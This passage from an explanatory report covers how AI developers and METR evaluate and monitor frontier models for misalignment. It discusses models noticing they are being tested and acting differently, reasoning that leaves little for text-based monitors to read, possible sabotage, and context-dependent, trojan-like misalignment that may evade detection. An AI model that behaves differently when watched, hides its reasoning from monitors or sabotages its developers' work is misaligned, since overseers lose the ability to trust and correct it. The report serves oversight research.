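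OpenAI has also checked whether its tests predict behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often each would misbehave.

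Monitoring continues after a model goes into use. For models used internally, Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists automated transcript reviews, isolated environments for running code and classifiers that block some actions before they happen. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed probes for practical use that detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. These probes are meant to catch misuse by people and do not address hidden aims in the model.

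Most of this monitoring relies on reading what models write, and that text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that could help with safety within about 18 months.

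Some monitors at Anthropic are already based on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team's caution deserves particular attention because the people who make the tools have the most opportunity to check them on commercial models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators have begun to check developers' conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. It judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

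The August *Risk Report* distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is closer to a trojan. Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely to exist, but for the context-dependent kind it argues only that the expected harm is low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

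Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

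If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the reassurance will weaken as they improve, even if every test result stays the same. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.
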